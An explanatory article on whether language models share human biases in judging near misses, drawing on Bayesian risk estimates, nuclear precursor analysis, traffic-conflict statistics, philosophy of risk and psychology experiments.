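# Whether language models inherit human biases about near misses when they judge risk

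## Near misses and the question for language models

A near miss is an event that could have ended in harm but did not, at least partly by chance. For example, two aircraft pass a few hundred feet apart, or a nurse happens to glance at a label and puts the wrong drug back. Airlines, hospitals and regulators collect reports of near misses because they are far more common than accidents and often have the same causes. Psychologists have found that people are sometimes too reassured by the safe outcome of a near miss and sometimes too frightened by the danger.

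Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people wrote, and researchers have begun to try them on incident reports. *Does one size fit all?*, a paper on how to evaluate language models for this work in hospitals, mentions over 28 million safety reports held outside healthcare facilities, with hardly any usable tools for analysing them. So it matters whether a model that reads such reports repeats people's mistakes about near misses.

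### One incident, told twice

Take an invented incident report:

> Two aircraft, each flying at 150 knots and 3,000 feet, crossed at right angles south of the airport. The controller had cleared both, expecting a gap of two miles. The second aircraft reached the crossing point 2.5 seconds after the first, and radar showed that they came within 450 feet of each other. Neither crew saw the other aircraft, and no alarm sounded. Both landed safely. In ten years this airspace has had two million flights, 40 passes closer than 500 feet (including this one), and no collisions.

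The calm version ends with "The second aircraft passed behind the first with 2.5 seconds to spare." The alarming version ends with "Two and a half seconds earlier, and the second aircraft would have hit the first."

Both endings restate a number already given in the body of the report, so neither adds evidence. A person or a model asked how likely a collision is in this airspace over the next year should therefore give the same answer for both versions. They can still judge the risk to be high, because both versions report that a planned gap of two miles shrank to 450 feet and no alarm sounded, which is evidence about how well the spacing and the alarms work.

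(One could object that an investigator who chooses to write "would have hit" is signalling concern, and that a sensible reader picks up the signal. That's fair, and a careful experiment would tell its readers that the wording was random. It is also why the measured distance stays fixed. If one version had said 80 feet, readers might have had a good reason to answer differently.)

### What the terms pick out

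Counterfactual closeness is how small a change to what happened would have produced the other outcome. In the invented incident, it is 2.5 seconds in both versions because both describe the same flights. The versions differ only in how close the accident seems. If a reader states a different risk for each version, the difference is a closeness effect. The proximity heuristic, which is the habit of judging how probable an accident is by how close it seemed to come to happening, would explain this effect.

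Official definitions of a near miss don't clearly separate distance, luck and fright. In *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents*, the FAA, the American aviation regulator, counts an event as a near midair collision if a collision was possible because the aircraft came within 500 feet, or if a pilot or crew member reports that a collision hazard existed. The invented incident qualifies on distance. At 900 feet it could still have qualified if one of the pilots had looked up and reported a hazard. An older official table, *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard*, grades an event as critical when chance, rather than anything the pilot did, prevented the collision, and adds that a separation under 100 feet would count as critical. The invented incident fits the first part of that description, because nobody took avoiding action, but not the second, because the aircraft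 were 450 feet apart. The US health agency's definition, quoted in *Does one size fit all?*, leaves out distance altogether and describes a near miss as "indistinguishable from a preventable adverse event except for the outcome".

Testing for outcome bias and hindsight bias requires a second version of the report, in which the aircraft collide. Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. A reader who calls the controller's clearance reasonable when the aircraft miss and careless when they collide shows outcome bias, but only if the reader knows everything relevant that the controller knew, as Baron and Hershey (1988) explain in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. Otherwise, the reader can fairly take the collision as evidence that the controller had some warning and ignored it.

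Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to see it as more predictable than it was. Suppose readers who don't know how a story ends put the chance of a collision at one in a million. A reader who knows about the crash shows hindsight bias by claiming that anyone would have said one in a thousand. Hindsight bias can add to outcome bias, because a bad outcome that looks predictable makes the decision look worse. Baron and Hershey separated the two by stating the odds. In one of their cases, readers were told that 8% of patients die from an operation, and only the patient's fate varied, so a harsher verdict could not come from a revised guess about the odds.

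A closeness effect is different from both biases. The aircraft miss each other in both the calm version and the alarming one, so readers have no difference in outcome to overweight. An experiment that replaces a safe ending with a crash can find a very large effect without showing whether closeness affects judgments of risk.

The base rate is how often an event happens in the relevant class of cases. Here, the base rate of close passes is 40 in two million flights, or one in 50,000. The record shows no collisions in those flights, but this does not mean the probability of a collision is zero. Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, attributes risky choices after near misses to neglect of the base rate. Here, that would mean focusing on the single case and ignoring the two million flights.

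Potential severity is also easy to confuse with probability. It is the harm an incident could plausibly have caused, rather than the harm it did cause. In both versions, that is the death of everyone aboard two aircraft. A safety office may rightly give the report top priority for that reason while thinking a collision next year very unlikely. If a model answers "high risk", it isn't clear whether it has rated severity or probability, so the question has to specify which one to rate.

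### Where a model's stated risk comes from

Developers begin making a language model by pretraining a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, on a very large amount of text. The network predicts each next word or piece of a word, and after each prediction an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next word more probable. The resulting base model continues the text it is given. Given the alarming version and the words "The risk of a collision is", it will tend to continue the way documents of that kind do.

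Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and give useful answers. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. The answers people prefer may not give the best estimates. If raters prefer answers that sound grave about a frightening report, RLHF could introduce a closeness effect that the base model never had, but it could also remove an existing one.

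Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events it gives a 10% chance will happen. A model's estimate for a single report can't show whether the model is calibrated, and its average estimate over many reports can mislead. Suppose the true yearly chance of some accident is 2% at every site, and a model estimates 1% after each calm report and 3% after each alarming one, with equal numbers of both. Its average estimate is 2%, which matches the true chance, even though each estimate is off by one percentage point.

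### Three meanings of "inherit"

People who say that language models inherit human biases may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that a model can describe a bias, that its answers show the bias, or that its bias came from human text or human ratings.

A transcript is enough to show that a chatbot can describe outcome bias. Current chatbots explain it competently, but that is little evidence of how they would rate the controller. Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) reports that the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji and a student asked ChatGPT what its implicit biases were, and it answered "I am a white male". A month later, it answered the same question with several paragraphs that deplored bias and described the system as rational, though biases in human data might limit it. Neither exchange measured a bias. People show the same gap between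 what they say and what they do. Baron and Hershey's participants felt that outcomes should not count, but still let them affect their ratings, and *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) replicated this with 692 people.

Testing whether a model's answers are biased requires an experiment. The researcher describes the same facts in calm and alarming wording, runs each version in many separate sessions, and compares the risks the model states. The researcher doesn't need to know the true risk of a collision, because both versions should get the same estimate. To call the result human-like, the researcher also needs people's answers to the same two versions.

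The separate sessions matter because results can depend on whether each participant sees one version of a case (a between-subjects design) or all of them (a within-subjects design). *Does Chat-GPT display scope insensitivity?* reports an informal test that asked the old model gpt-3.5-turbo how much a company should spend on a problem. The suggested sum did not grow in proportion to the number of employees affected. When all the questions went into one chat, the effect vanished, presumably because the model kept its answers consistent with the earlier ones.

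The claim about origin is the hardest to establish, and people often assume it when they make the claim about answers. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) gives the usual argument, that models tend to reflect human-like biases because they learn from text that people wrote. This is plausible. People overestimate memorable hazards such as plane crashes, and *CogBias* (2026) suggests that whatever appears often or strikingly in the training text may weigh too heavily in a model's answers. But a model could reach the same answers without copying people. The scope insensitivity test distinguishes between biases that a model "inherited" from its data and useful rules of thumb that it "discovered". A closeness effect might easily be a discovered rule. In real records, closer passes probably do go with more dangerous airspace, and a model that had learned this sound rule could misapply it to two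 reports that differ only in their last sentence.

Finding where a bias comes from requires changing the training and seeing whether the bias changes. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) did this with two older open models, training each on the instruction data originally used for the other and then scoring the resulting models on 32 biases. The pattern of biases followed the pretrained model more than the instruction data. This is good evidence about which stage of training the biases come from, but weaker evidence about human bias in the text, since two base models differ in much besides that. The swap also did not involve human ratings. A cleaner test of the text's influence would pretrain twin models on collections of text that differ only in how they describe near misses, but Itzhak and colleagues consider pretraining a model from scratch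 on different text too costly to be realistic. Testing the influence of human ratings would require comparing the same model just before and just after RLHF, and checking whether the raters favoured the biased answers.

Reading about a bias may also lead a model to show it. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested GPT-4o for loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. With no paper to read, the model weighed losses about 1.09 times as heavily as gains. After it read the abstract of a paper that reports strong loss aversion in people and treats it as a bias, the figure was 1.79. If the same happened in training, text full of warnings about near-miss errors might teach models to make them. The prompt's wording weakens this evidence somewhat, because it told the model to answer using only the information provided, which comes close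 to asking it to choose as the people in the paper did. The experiment also put the abstract in the prompt, whereas inherited biases would come from training text.

### Which human error, and how direct the evidence is

People misjudge near misses in two directions, so saying that a model judges them "like humans" could predict either error. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) include both directions in their title, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*. A resilient near miss is one whose description shows that the system or person withstood the danger, and it tends to reassure people. A vulnerable near miss is one whose description shows that only luck prevented the harm, and it tends to alarm them. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for workplace safety professionals, reports that people find near misses reassuring much more often than alarming, and that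 the two labels describe ways of seeing an event more than kinds of event. For example, in the invented incident, the same two aircraft on the same two tracks read as a resilient near miss if the description adds "The spacing rules left enough room" and as a vulnerable one if it adds "Only luck kept them apart."

A model with human biases might therefore state a risk that is too low or too high, depending on how the near miss is described. If a researcher mixed both kinds of description and averaged the answers, the errors could cancel, and the researcher could conclude that the model had no bias. A usable prediction has to specify the wording and the direction of the error. It also needs a solid human result for comparison, and some human results are not solid. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures for the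 classic 1975 hindsight experiment.

Hardly any of the evidence on language models is direct. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have repeated the classic human near-miss studies on a model, or to have given a model two versions of the same incident that differ in how close it seemed to come to harm. The existing studies test related effects.

The most closely related study, *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), is about luck. It used 256 invented tasks, each with two tools, one more reliable than the other. In the condition most relevant here, the better tool had just failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that failure, and a fresh session of the same model read the lesson and the full record of both tools, then chose a tool for the next run. Across 11 current models, the sessions picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they read an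 irrelevant note instead. Chance misled the models, as it misleads people who read about near misses. But the failure actually happened, so the result shows how models respond to outcomes, not to how close an outcome came to happening.

*SIREN-Bench* (2026) tests how well small open models sort driving scenes into normal, near-miss and collision. The most accurate model got 70.48% right by favouring "normal", the most common class, but it identified no near miss or collision correctly. The benchmark measures whether models can recognise a near miss, but it doesn't measure how much risk they would infer from one.

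Several groups have tested language models for hindsight bias, and *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) lists their work. It also lists conflicting results on the human preference for leaving things as they are: one study found that models on average preferred change, and another found the human pattern. A result from one test may therefore not hold in another. Results can also differ between biases in the same model, as they did for GPT-4, an older model. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, GPT-4 rated a treatment as inappropriate in 85% of cases when the patient did badly and in none when the patient did well. PsyPost calls this hindsight bias, but it is closer to outcome bias as defined above, because GPT-4 was rating the treatment decision. Yet GPT-4 showed almost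 no base-rate neglect: it correctly worked out the probability of disease about 94% of the time for common diseases and 93% for rare ones. If Kirshner is right that base-rate neglect drives the risky choices people make after a near miss, then GPT-4 may have been unlikely to make that error despite its outcome bias, at least where the report stated the base rate as a number.

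## How much a near miss should change a risk estimate

To call a judgment about a near miss biased, a researcher needs a benchmark for how much the near miss should change the estimated risk. The simplest benchmark treats accident risk as the rate of dangerous events, such as close passes per flight, multiplied by the conversion chance, which is the chance that a dangerous event becomes an accident. A near miss is a dangerous event that ended harmlessly, so it raises the estimated rate and lowers the estimated conversion chance, and the two changes partly cancel.

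### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 operations have produced 10 dangerous events and no accidents. The estimated rate of dangerous events is 0.01 per operation. The chance that a dangerous event becomes an accident is harder to estimate because the record contains no accidents.

Statisticians often describe an unknown chance with a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the values from 0 to 1. Its shape depends on two numbers, which act like counts of earlier accidents and harmless events. Beta(1,9) expresses roughly the confidence of someone who has seen one accident and nine harmless events. Its average is 1/10, and it leaves a 4% probability that the conversion chance is above 0.3. Each new accident adds one to the first number, and each new harmless event adds one to the second. After the 10 harmless events, Beta(1,9) becomes Beta(1,19), whose average is 1/20, or 0.05. The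 estimated risk is therefore 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or one accident in 2,000 operations.

Here is how the estimate changes with the next operation:

| Operation 1,001 | Rate | Conversion chance | Estimated risk | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing dangerous | 10/1,001 | 1/20 | 0.00050 | −0.1% |
| Near miss | 11/1,001 | 1/21 | 0.00052 | +5% |
| Accident | 11/1,001 | 2/21 | 0.00105 | +109% |

An accident would double the estimate, while a near miss raises it by about 5%.

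That 5% depends on what the estimator already knows. If long experience has fixed the conversion chance at 0.05, one more harmless event can't lower it, and the estimate rises by 10%. AIHA describes safety professionals as taking the ratio of near misses to accidents as known, so a near miss reminds them of the danger. Someone who doesn't know the ratio also learns about it from each harmless near miss. If they already know the rate, the near miss can only lower the conversion chance, and the estimate falls by 5%. The estimate also falls by 5% when near misses occur at the expected rate. After 99 more uneventful operations and then one near miss, the rate is still 0.01, but the conversion chance has dropped to 1/21. So a person who feels slightly safer after a near miss isn't necessarily making a mistake.

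The starting belief affects the level of the estimate far more than it affects the change. Someone who began with Beta(1,99) would put the risk at about 0.00009 instead of 0.0005, less than a fifth as high, but would raise it by 9% after the extra near miss, which is not so far from 5%. This is useful for anyone testing for bias, because two sensible people can disagree widely about the level and still agree that a single near miss shouldn't triple it. (The first near miss in a new operation is an exception. With no earlier events to dilute it, it can rightly change the estimated rate a great deal.)

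The invented airspace has a longer record, with 40 close passes and no collisions in two million flights. With the same Beta(1,9) prior, the fortieth pass raises the estimated risk of a collision by about half of one per cent. Both the calm and the alarming version should produce that change.

### When a thin margin is evidence

The worked example treats all near misses alike, but in real ones, details such as the margin can matter. A thin margin is evidence of danger if it is more likely with weak defences than with sound ones.

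Suppose a lifting cable holds a five-tonne load, and an inspection afterwards finds that it would have snapped at 5.1 tonnes. The 0.1-tonne margin is a direct measure of the cable's strength. Anyone who lowered their estimate of the chance that a near miss becomes an accident because this lift was safe would be badly wrong.

The silent alarm in the invented incident is evidence of the same kind. Suppose a working alarm goes off in 95% of passes closer than 500 feet, and a faulty one in only 50%. Silence is then ten times as likely with a faulty alarm (50%) as with a working one (5%). If the safety office had put the chance of a fault at one in ten, it should now put it at ten in nineteen, slightly more than half. That increase could raise the conversion chance by much more than one harmless outcome lowers it.

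The lost two-mile gap shows that the spacing failed, but the exact distance between the aircraft is harder to interpret. Once the spacing had failed, whether they were 450 or 300 feet apart may have depended on whether a passenger was slow to sit down before take-off. If slow passengers are as common in safe airspace as in dangerous airspace, that difference is noise and shouldn't change the risk estimate. How much the 150 feet should matter in any one report depends on what caused the difference.

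### How nuclear regulators measure closeness

The nuclear industry defines the closeness of a near miss by the conditional probability of an accident, rather than by distance or fright. This is the chance that the accident would have followed, given what had already gone wrong. *The fair reward problem* (2019) treats a near miss as closer when this probability is higher, and *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) describes this probability as an estimate of the defence that remained.

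The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has calculated such probabilities since 1979 for "accident precursors", events that could have led to core damage (serious damage to the reactor's fuel). According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), plants must report safety-related events. Analysts then enter the failures that happened into a computer model of the plant as facts, and calculate the chance that enough of the remaining defences would also fail for core damage to occur.

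In a simplified case, a reactor loses its outside power supply. It has two backup generators, each with a 1 in 20 chance of failing, and if both fail, the operators have a 1 in 10 chance of not restoring power in time. Assuming the failures are independent, the conditional probability of core damage is 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/10, or 1 in 4,000. If one generator was already out of service for repairs, the probability is 1/20 × 1/10, or 1 in 200. Both cases involve the same power cut and end harmlessly, but core damage was 20 times more likely in the second. Something similar happened at the Catawba plant in 1996, when a storm cut the outside power and one backup generator could not supply its circuit for almost two and a half hours. The NRC put the conditional probability of core damage at 2 in 1,000.

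Closeness in this sense can differ sharply from how frightening an event sounds. In 2002, the Davis-Besse plant had cracked nozzles, a degraded lid on its reactor vessel, and emergency cooling equipment that might have clogged or failed when needed. No accident sequence had begun. Yet the NRC calculated that these conditions had added 6 in 1,000 to the probability of core damage, well above the 1 in 1,000 at which it calls a precursor significant. In March 2024, by contrast, a transformer at the Waterford plant caught fire, the reactor shut down automatically, and the fire brigade took 41 minutes to put out the blaze. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), the conditional probability of core damage was 6 in a million, too low to count as a precursor at that plant. The Davis-Besse figure was a thousand times higher, but a reader who ranked the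 two events by how frightening they sound could easily put the fire first.

Counting near misses is therefore a poor substitute for weighing them by risk. The NRC found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, those two each carried about 67 times as much risk as one of the others.

Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, gives an example in which near misses stayed about as frequent but became less likely to turn into accidents. Analysts examined about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979, found 169 precursors, and estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. Using the same criteria for 1980 and 1981, they found precursors about as often, but the estimate fell to 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years. Sattison credits more reliable systems, added protection and fewer linked failures. He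 recommends ranking types of precursor by both frequency and risk, because frequent events indicate weaknesses in the plant and high-risk events indicate thin protection.

The method's estimates depend on the quality of the plant model, and it can't produce an estimate for an event the model can't represent, however close that event came to an accident. In 1990, analysts identified 28 precursors and set aside another 53 potentially significant events because they couldn't practically analyse them or lacked the information.

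### From near-collisions to crashes

Road-safety researchers rarely have a model of every defence, so they measure margins instead. Time to collision is the number of seconds before two vehicles on a collision course would hit if neither driver reacted, calculated as the distance between them divided by their closing speed. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. The 2.5 seconds in the invented incident is roughly a post-encroachment time. Salah, Li and Wang (2026) reviewed 56 sources in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* and concluded that no single measure works everywhere. Simple time to collision suits cars following each other, while post-encroachment time suits crossing paths but is available only after the event.

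A crash is a margin of zero, and researchers estimate how often it will happen with extreme value theory, which deals with values beyond those observed so far. They take the encounters with margins below some threshold, fit a curve to how quickly these encounters become rarer as the margin shrinks, and extend the curve to zero. In a common version, an encounter below the threshold has a probability of (1 + ξm/σ)^(−1/ξ) of being a crash, where m is the threshold in seconds, σ describes how spread out the margins are, and ξ describes the shape of the curve's tail. As in the two-factor formula, multiplying this probability by the yearly number of encounters below the threshold gives the expected number of crashes per year.

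The National Academies' *Extreme Value Analysis* applies the theory to cars drifting off a 2.3-mile stretch of motorway in Michigan. Researchers had recordings of 117 drives by 43 drivers, none of whom left the road. They used the smallest time to the road's edge on each drive to estimate that about one in two million drives would end in a departure. With 65,755 vehicles a day, that means about 12 departures a year. The road actually had 1.8 road-departure crashes a year, so they inferred that the conversion chance, the share of departures that become crashes, is about 15%. Because they calculated this figure by dividing real crashes by estimated departures, the match with the crash record is automatic and doesn't test the method. They also admit that the data are sparse, and extending a curve from 117 drives to two million is a large extrapolation.

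Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, tested predictions against crash records. They simulated traffic at five junctions in Leeds, using a model trained on recordings of real traffic, and extrapolated crash rates from the simulated near-collisions. When they averaged separate estimates from five simulated hours, the predictions fell within the 95% interval for the real crash rate at all five junctions. When they pooled the five hours before estimating, the predictions did so at three. The intervals were wide, so for a junction with one crash a year, any prediction from 0.21 to 2.92 counted as a success. At one such junction, the two methods predicted 1.79 and 0.01 crashes a year from the same simulated traffic. Still, the near-collisions were far better evidence than the simulated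 crashes, which implied 47,304 crashes a year at a junction that had fewer than three.

Small changes in the tail can explain swings of this size. With a threshold of one second and σ of 0.2, a ξ of −0.1 gives a crash chance of about 1 in 1,000, and a ξ of −0.2 gives zero. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, object that such assumptions about the tail are strong and hard to check. They also note that many encounters with less than 1.5 seconds to collision end safely, and conclude that margins are reliable for ranking encounters by severity but not for estimating absolute risk. For a model that triages incidents, this would support using a measured margin to help decide which report to read first, but would count against converting the margin directly into a probability.

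The conversion chance also varies from place to place, so a rate from one place can be badly misleading in another. Safety managers have long used Heinrich's triangle, a theory from the 1930s. According to *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018), the theory assumes a characteristic ratio of minor to severe incidents and similar causes for both. If the ratio were the same everywhere, counting near misses would be enough to estimate risk. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking with police-reported crashes on roads in Virginia and California. Roads with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, but the coefficient linking the two was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. The study counts events and doesn't measure how close each came to a crash, so it provides little evidence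 about margins.

### Whether closeness is itself a kind of risk

All these methods treat risk as a matter of probability. Some philosophers instead hold a modal account of risk. Duncan Pritchard and Timothy Williamson developed this account, and Grossi (2025) partly defends it in *Are all truths maximally risky?* On this account, a bad event is risky if it happens in some close possible world, meaning a complete way things could have gone that differs little from how they actually went. The closer the nearest world where it happens, the greater the risk.

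Pritchard's example is a lottery in which everyone must take part and the winner is tortured. With a billion tickets, any one player will almost certainly escape. But that player's number could easily have been drawn, so on the modal account the risk is high, and adding another billion tickets doesn't reduce it.

If this account is right, sensitivity to closeness isn't necessarily an error. The two aircraft would have collided if one of them had been 2.5 seconds earlier, so a world in which they collide is close to the actual one, and that alone would make the flights risky. It wouldn't matter that a slow passenger produced the margin. A psychologist who calls someone biased for judging a 300-foot pass riskier than a 450-foot one would be assuming that risk means probability.

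However, the nearest world with a collision is equally close in the calm and alarming versions of the invented report, so a reader who states different risks for them is wrong on either account. The modal account also gives no reason to change a stated probability, so it can't justify changing the answer when a reader is asked for the chance of a collision next year.

Critics think the modal account fails even as an account of risk. The actual world is closer to itself than any other world is, so the account assigns maximal risk to anything bad that is actually true. Suppose someone is about to drill into the wall of a 1970s house in Western Australia and wonders about asbestos. If the wall does contain asbestos, the account makes the risk maximal, however unlikely asbestos seemed. Calling the risk low would then imply that there is no asbestos, yet it makes sense to say "the risk is low,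 but there might be some". Smith (2023), in *An objection to the modal account of risk*, develops this objection and asks whether risk is objective or varies with perspective.

Other objections concern how the modal account compares risks. In one example, a player holds all but one of the tickets in a large lottery but loses to a second player, who holds the last ticket. The account implies that the first player ran a greater risk of losing than the second, which seems backwards. Likewise, if a fair die lands on six, the account implies that a six was riskier than any other result, and even riskier than "anything from one to five".

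Grossi accepts that all truths are maximally risky and tries to make this seem less strange. Someone who gets shot was not safe from being shot, whatever the odds, and risk is the opposite of safety. Similarly, a man who has lived for over a month above buried nuclear waste that will kill him is clearly at high risk of dying from it, and it would be odd to add that the risk of there being waste under his garden is low. Pritchard replies that the asbestos case confuses the actual risk with the assessment that a person's information supports.

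These replies make the modal account more coherent, but not much more useful to a safety office, which has to act on the information it has. The account also ignores the number of near misses. Suppose that in ten years one airspace has had a single pass at 100 feet and another has had 40 passes at 110 feet, with everything else equal. If only the closest possible collision counts, the first airspace is riskier. But an office deciding where to send its inspectors needs the expected number of collisions, which depends more on the 40 passes than on the ten-foot difference. Hirvelä and Paterson, in *A unified theory of risk*, try to allow for both number and closeness by making risk depend on the proportion of possible worlds in which the harm happens and on how close those worlds are.

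Grossi takes a pluralist view, on which the probabilistic and modal notions of risk are both legitimate and people often confuse them because they use them together. Grossi argues that the objections about dice and lotteries rely on intuitions about probability. If pluralism is right, whether an answer is an error depends on how the question is worded. Someone asked "How risky was that flight?" may reasonably answer according to how close the aircraft came, but if asked "How probable is a collision here in the next year?", they may use the margin only as evidence about the rate of dangerous events or the conversion chance.

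## How people misjudge near misses

Psychologists have found that near misses can alarm people too much or reassure them too much, but mostly in separate experiments with different questions. The alarm depends on how close the accident seemed, and people don't judge closeness by distance alone.

### When people say "almost"

In 1990, Daniel Kahneman and Carol Varey argued that the feeling that something almost happened depends on two kinds of probability. A disposition is the chance of an outcome before an episode begins, and a propensity is its chance as the episode unfolds. Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, in *Understanding "almost"*, illustrate this with a penalty kick. A reliable striker has a strong disposition to score, but a shot heading for the post has a propensity to miss. Kahneman and Varey thought people ignore dispositions if nothing in the episode supports them. In the invented airspace,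 the disposition is the tiny chance of a collision on an ordinary flight, and the propensity is the much larger chance once both aircraft are heading for the same point. Someone who judges closeness by propensity alone, and then judges probability by closeness, will ignore the base rate.

Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum tested what kind of closeness people mean by "almost". They showed 40 people eight drawings of a boy throwing a ball towards a target area, and asked how much they agreed that the ball "almost reached" it. The throws were long or short and high or low, and in half the drawings a wall stood in front of the target. In two of the drawings with a wall, the ball stopped at the same spot, but the high throw needed only a little more force to clear the wall, while the low one needed much more.

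For each drawing, the researchers used a physics simulation to calculate the smallest extra push needed to get the ball into the target. This causal distance correlated with people's average ratings at 0.94, compared with 0.82 for the plain distance between ball and target. The comparison rests on only eight averages, so the effect of the wall is better evidence. The wall lowered the ratings more for low throws, as the causal model predicts. By the same logic, two aircraft that would have collided if one had been a second earlier should seem closer to disaster than two that pass at the same distance on parallel tracks.

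Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum also suspected that expectations matter, contrary to Kahneman and Varey. If Gerstenberg lost to Michael Jordan at basketball by 11 points to 10, it would sound natural to say that he almost beat Jordan, but if he won by the same score, it would sound odd to say that Jordan almost beat him. In their first test of this idea, a line of text under each drawing said whether the boy normally reached the target, but it made no difference to another 40 people.

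A third group of 40 saw a picture of a darts player's practice throws beside the throw that counted. They rated each throw that counted from −50 ("missed the center region") to 50 ("almost hit the center region"). The average rating was 20 for close throws and −24 for distant ones. It was 8 when the player had practised badly and −12 when the player had practised well. Even when the throw landed far from the centre, 15 of the 40 people leaned towards "almost hit" if the player had practised badly, compared with five if the player had practised well.

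The evidence on expectations consists of one successful test and one failed test. If the successful result also holds for accidents, the same close pass will seem nearer to disaster in airspace with an excellent safety record than in airspace known to be dangerous. Anyone who turned this feeling into a probability would raise their estimate because of the excellent record, when the record is a reason to lower it.

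Wording can also suggest closeness. Xie and Beck (2022), in *The Bidirectional Relation Between Counterfactual Thinking and Closeness, Controllability, and Exceptionality*, gave students pairs of stories in which, for example, two travellers missed a flight. One traveller talked about how things could have gone differently, and the other only described what had happened. Readers tended to infer that the first had come closer to catching the flight, and one such remark had as much effect as several. The inference was sensible because the stories didn't say how late either traveller was, and people do dwell more on narrow misses. Both versions of the invented incident give the distance and the time, so their readers don't have the same reason to infer closeness from the wording.

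Jean-Louis Dessalles offers a different account, in which an outcome seems unexpected when it is easy to describe but would take a lot of information to produce. *Simplicity Effects in the Experience of Near-Miss* (Dessalles, 2011) reports an experiment in which 89 people ranked how disappointed players would be when a dot stopped just outside a winning zone. For a dot one cell short of the zone on a strip of 48 cells, his formula gives log₂(48) − 1, or 4.6 bits of unexpectedness. The account correctly predicts that narrower misses disappoint more, but it wrongly predicts that a wide miss of a single winning zone would disappoint more than a miss when the zone is split into four pieces. The account deals with disappointment, and Dessalles leaves open how that relates to probability.

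### When closeness alarms

Xie and Beck describe a case devised by the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen. Two people are walking together down a path when an icicle falls and hits one of them. Looking back, people often say that the person who escaped had been more likely to be hit than the person who was struck. Teigen's explanation is that people compare what happened with the nearest alternative. For the person who escaped, that alternative is being hit, which is so easy to imagine that it seems probable.

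This answer is wrong on any account of risk. The two were walking side by side, so their chances of being hit were about equal beforehand, and being hit is, if anything, evidence of having been in the more dangerous spot. The modal account doesn't support the answer either, because it would make the risk greatest for the person who was hit.

It is also the opposite of what hindsight bias would produce. Someone with hindsight bias would think the icicle had always been likely to hit the person it hit. The effect of closeness must therefore have outweighed any hindsight bias in these judgments.

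Teigen named this habit the proximity heuristic and tested it in six experiments, published in 2005. In one, it led people to exaggerate the probability of death in risky situations. In two others, people sometimes judged death more probable after a near-accident than after an accident. They also considered near-accidents at least as good as accidents for predicting future disasters. The heuristic affected how people talked about their own and other people's chances, and how they prepared to avoid a disaster.

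Some of these answers may not be mistakes. If a driver hits a lamp post and walks away, the crash was clearly survivable, but nobody knows how a crash would have ended for a driver who stopped an inch short of a lorry. It could therefore be reasonable to assign the second driver a higher probability of death. The icicle case avoids this problem because the same icicle threatened both people.

The belief that near-accidents are good predictors is even easier to defend. Their frequency makes them useful, although Teigen counts it against them, along with their being less serious than accidents. Suppose one site averages 40 near misses a year and another averages 60, and both have one accident for every 100 near misses. In a given year, the more dangerous site will record more near misses than the other about 97% of the time, but more accidents only about a third of the time, because often neither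 site has an accident. The belief is mistaken if it is about single events, because one accident should usually raise the estimated risk far more than one near miss.

None of these comparisons isolates a closeness effect as defined here, because the actual outcome changes along with the apparent closeness. They do suggest that the stated probability would be higher when the harm seems closer.

### When a lucky escape reassures

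Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decision making at Georgetown University, found the opposite error. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. People rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure. Only chance separated the near miss from the failure, so rating the manager differently in those two cases is outcome bias.

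Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change people's choices. In one experiment, they gave everyone the same data on failures, but only one group read a final paragraph about near misses. Across these studies, people who knew about near misses were more likely to choose the riskier option and felt less at risk, though they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that people work out statistical risk by following rules, while felt risk comes from association, so a run of harmless outcomes can lower it.

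This makes the choice harder to defend as learning from evidence. A harmless near miss can be a reason to lower the conversion chance, but someone who took the near misses as evidence of safety should also have lowered the probability. The choice could still be defended if the people who hadn't read about near misses were too timid, because feeling safer may then have moved the others towards the best choice. To show that the riskier choice was worse, a researcher has to compare it with the option that has the best expected result.

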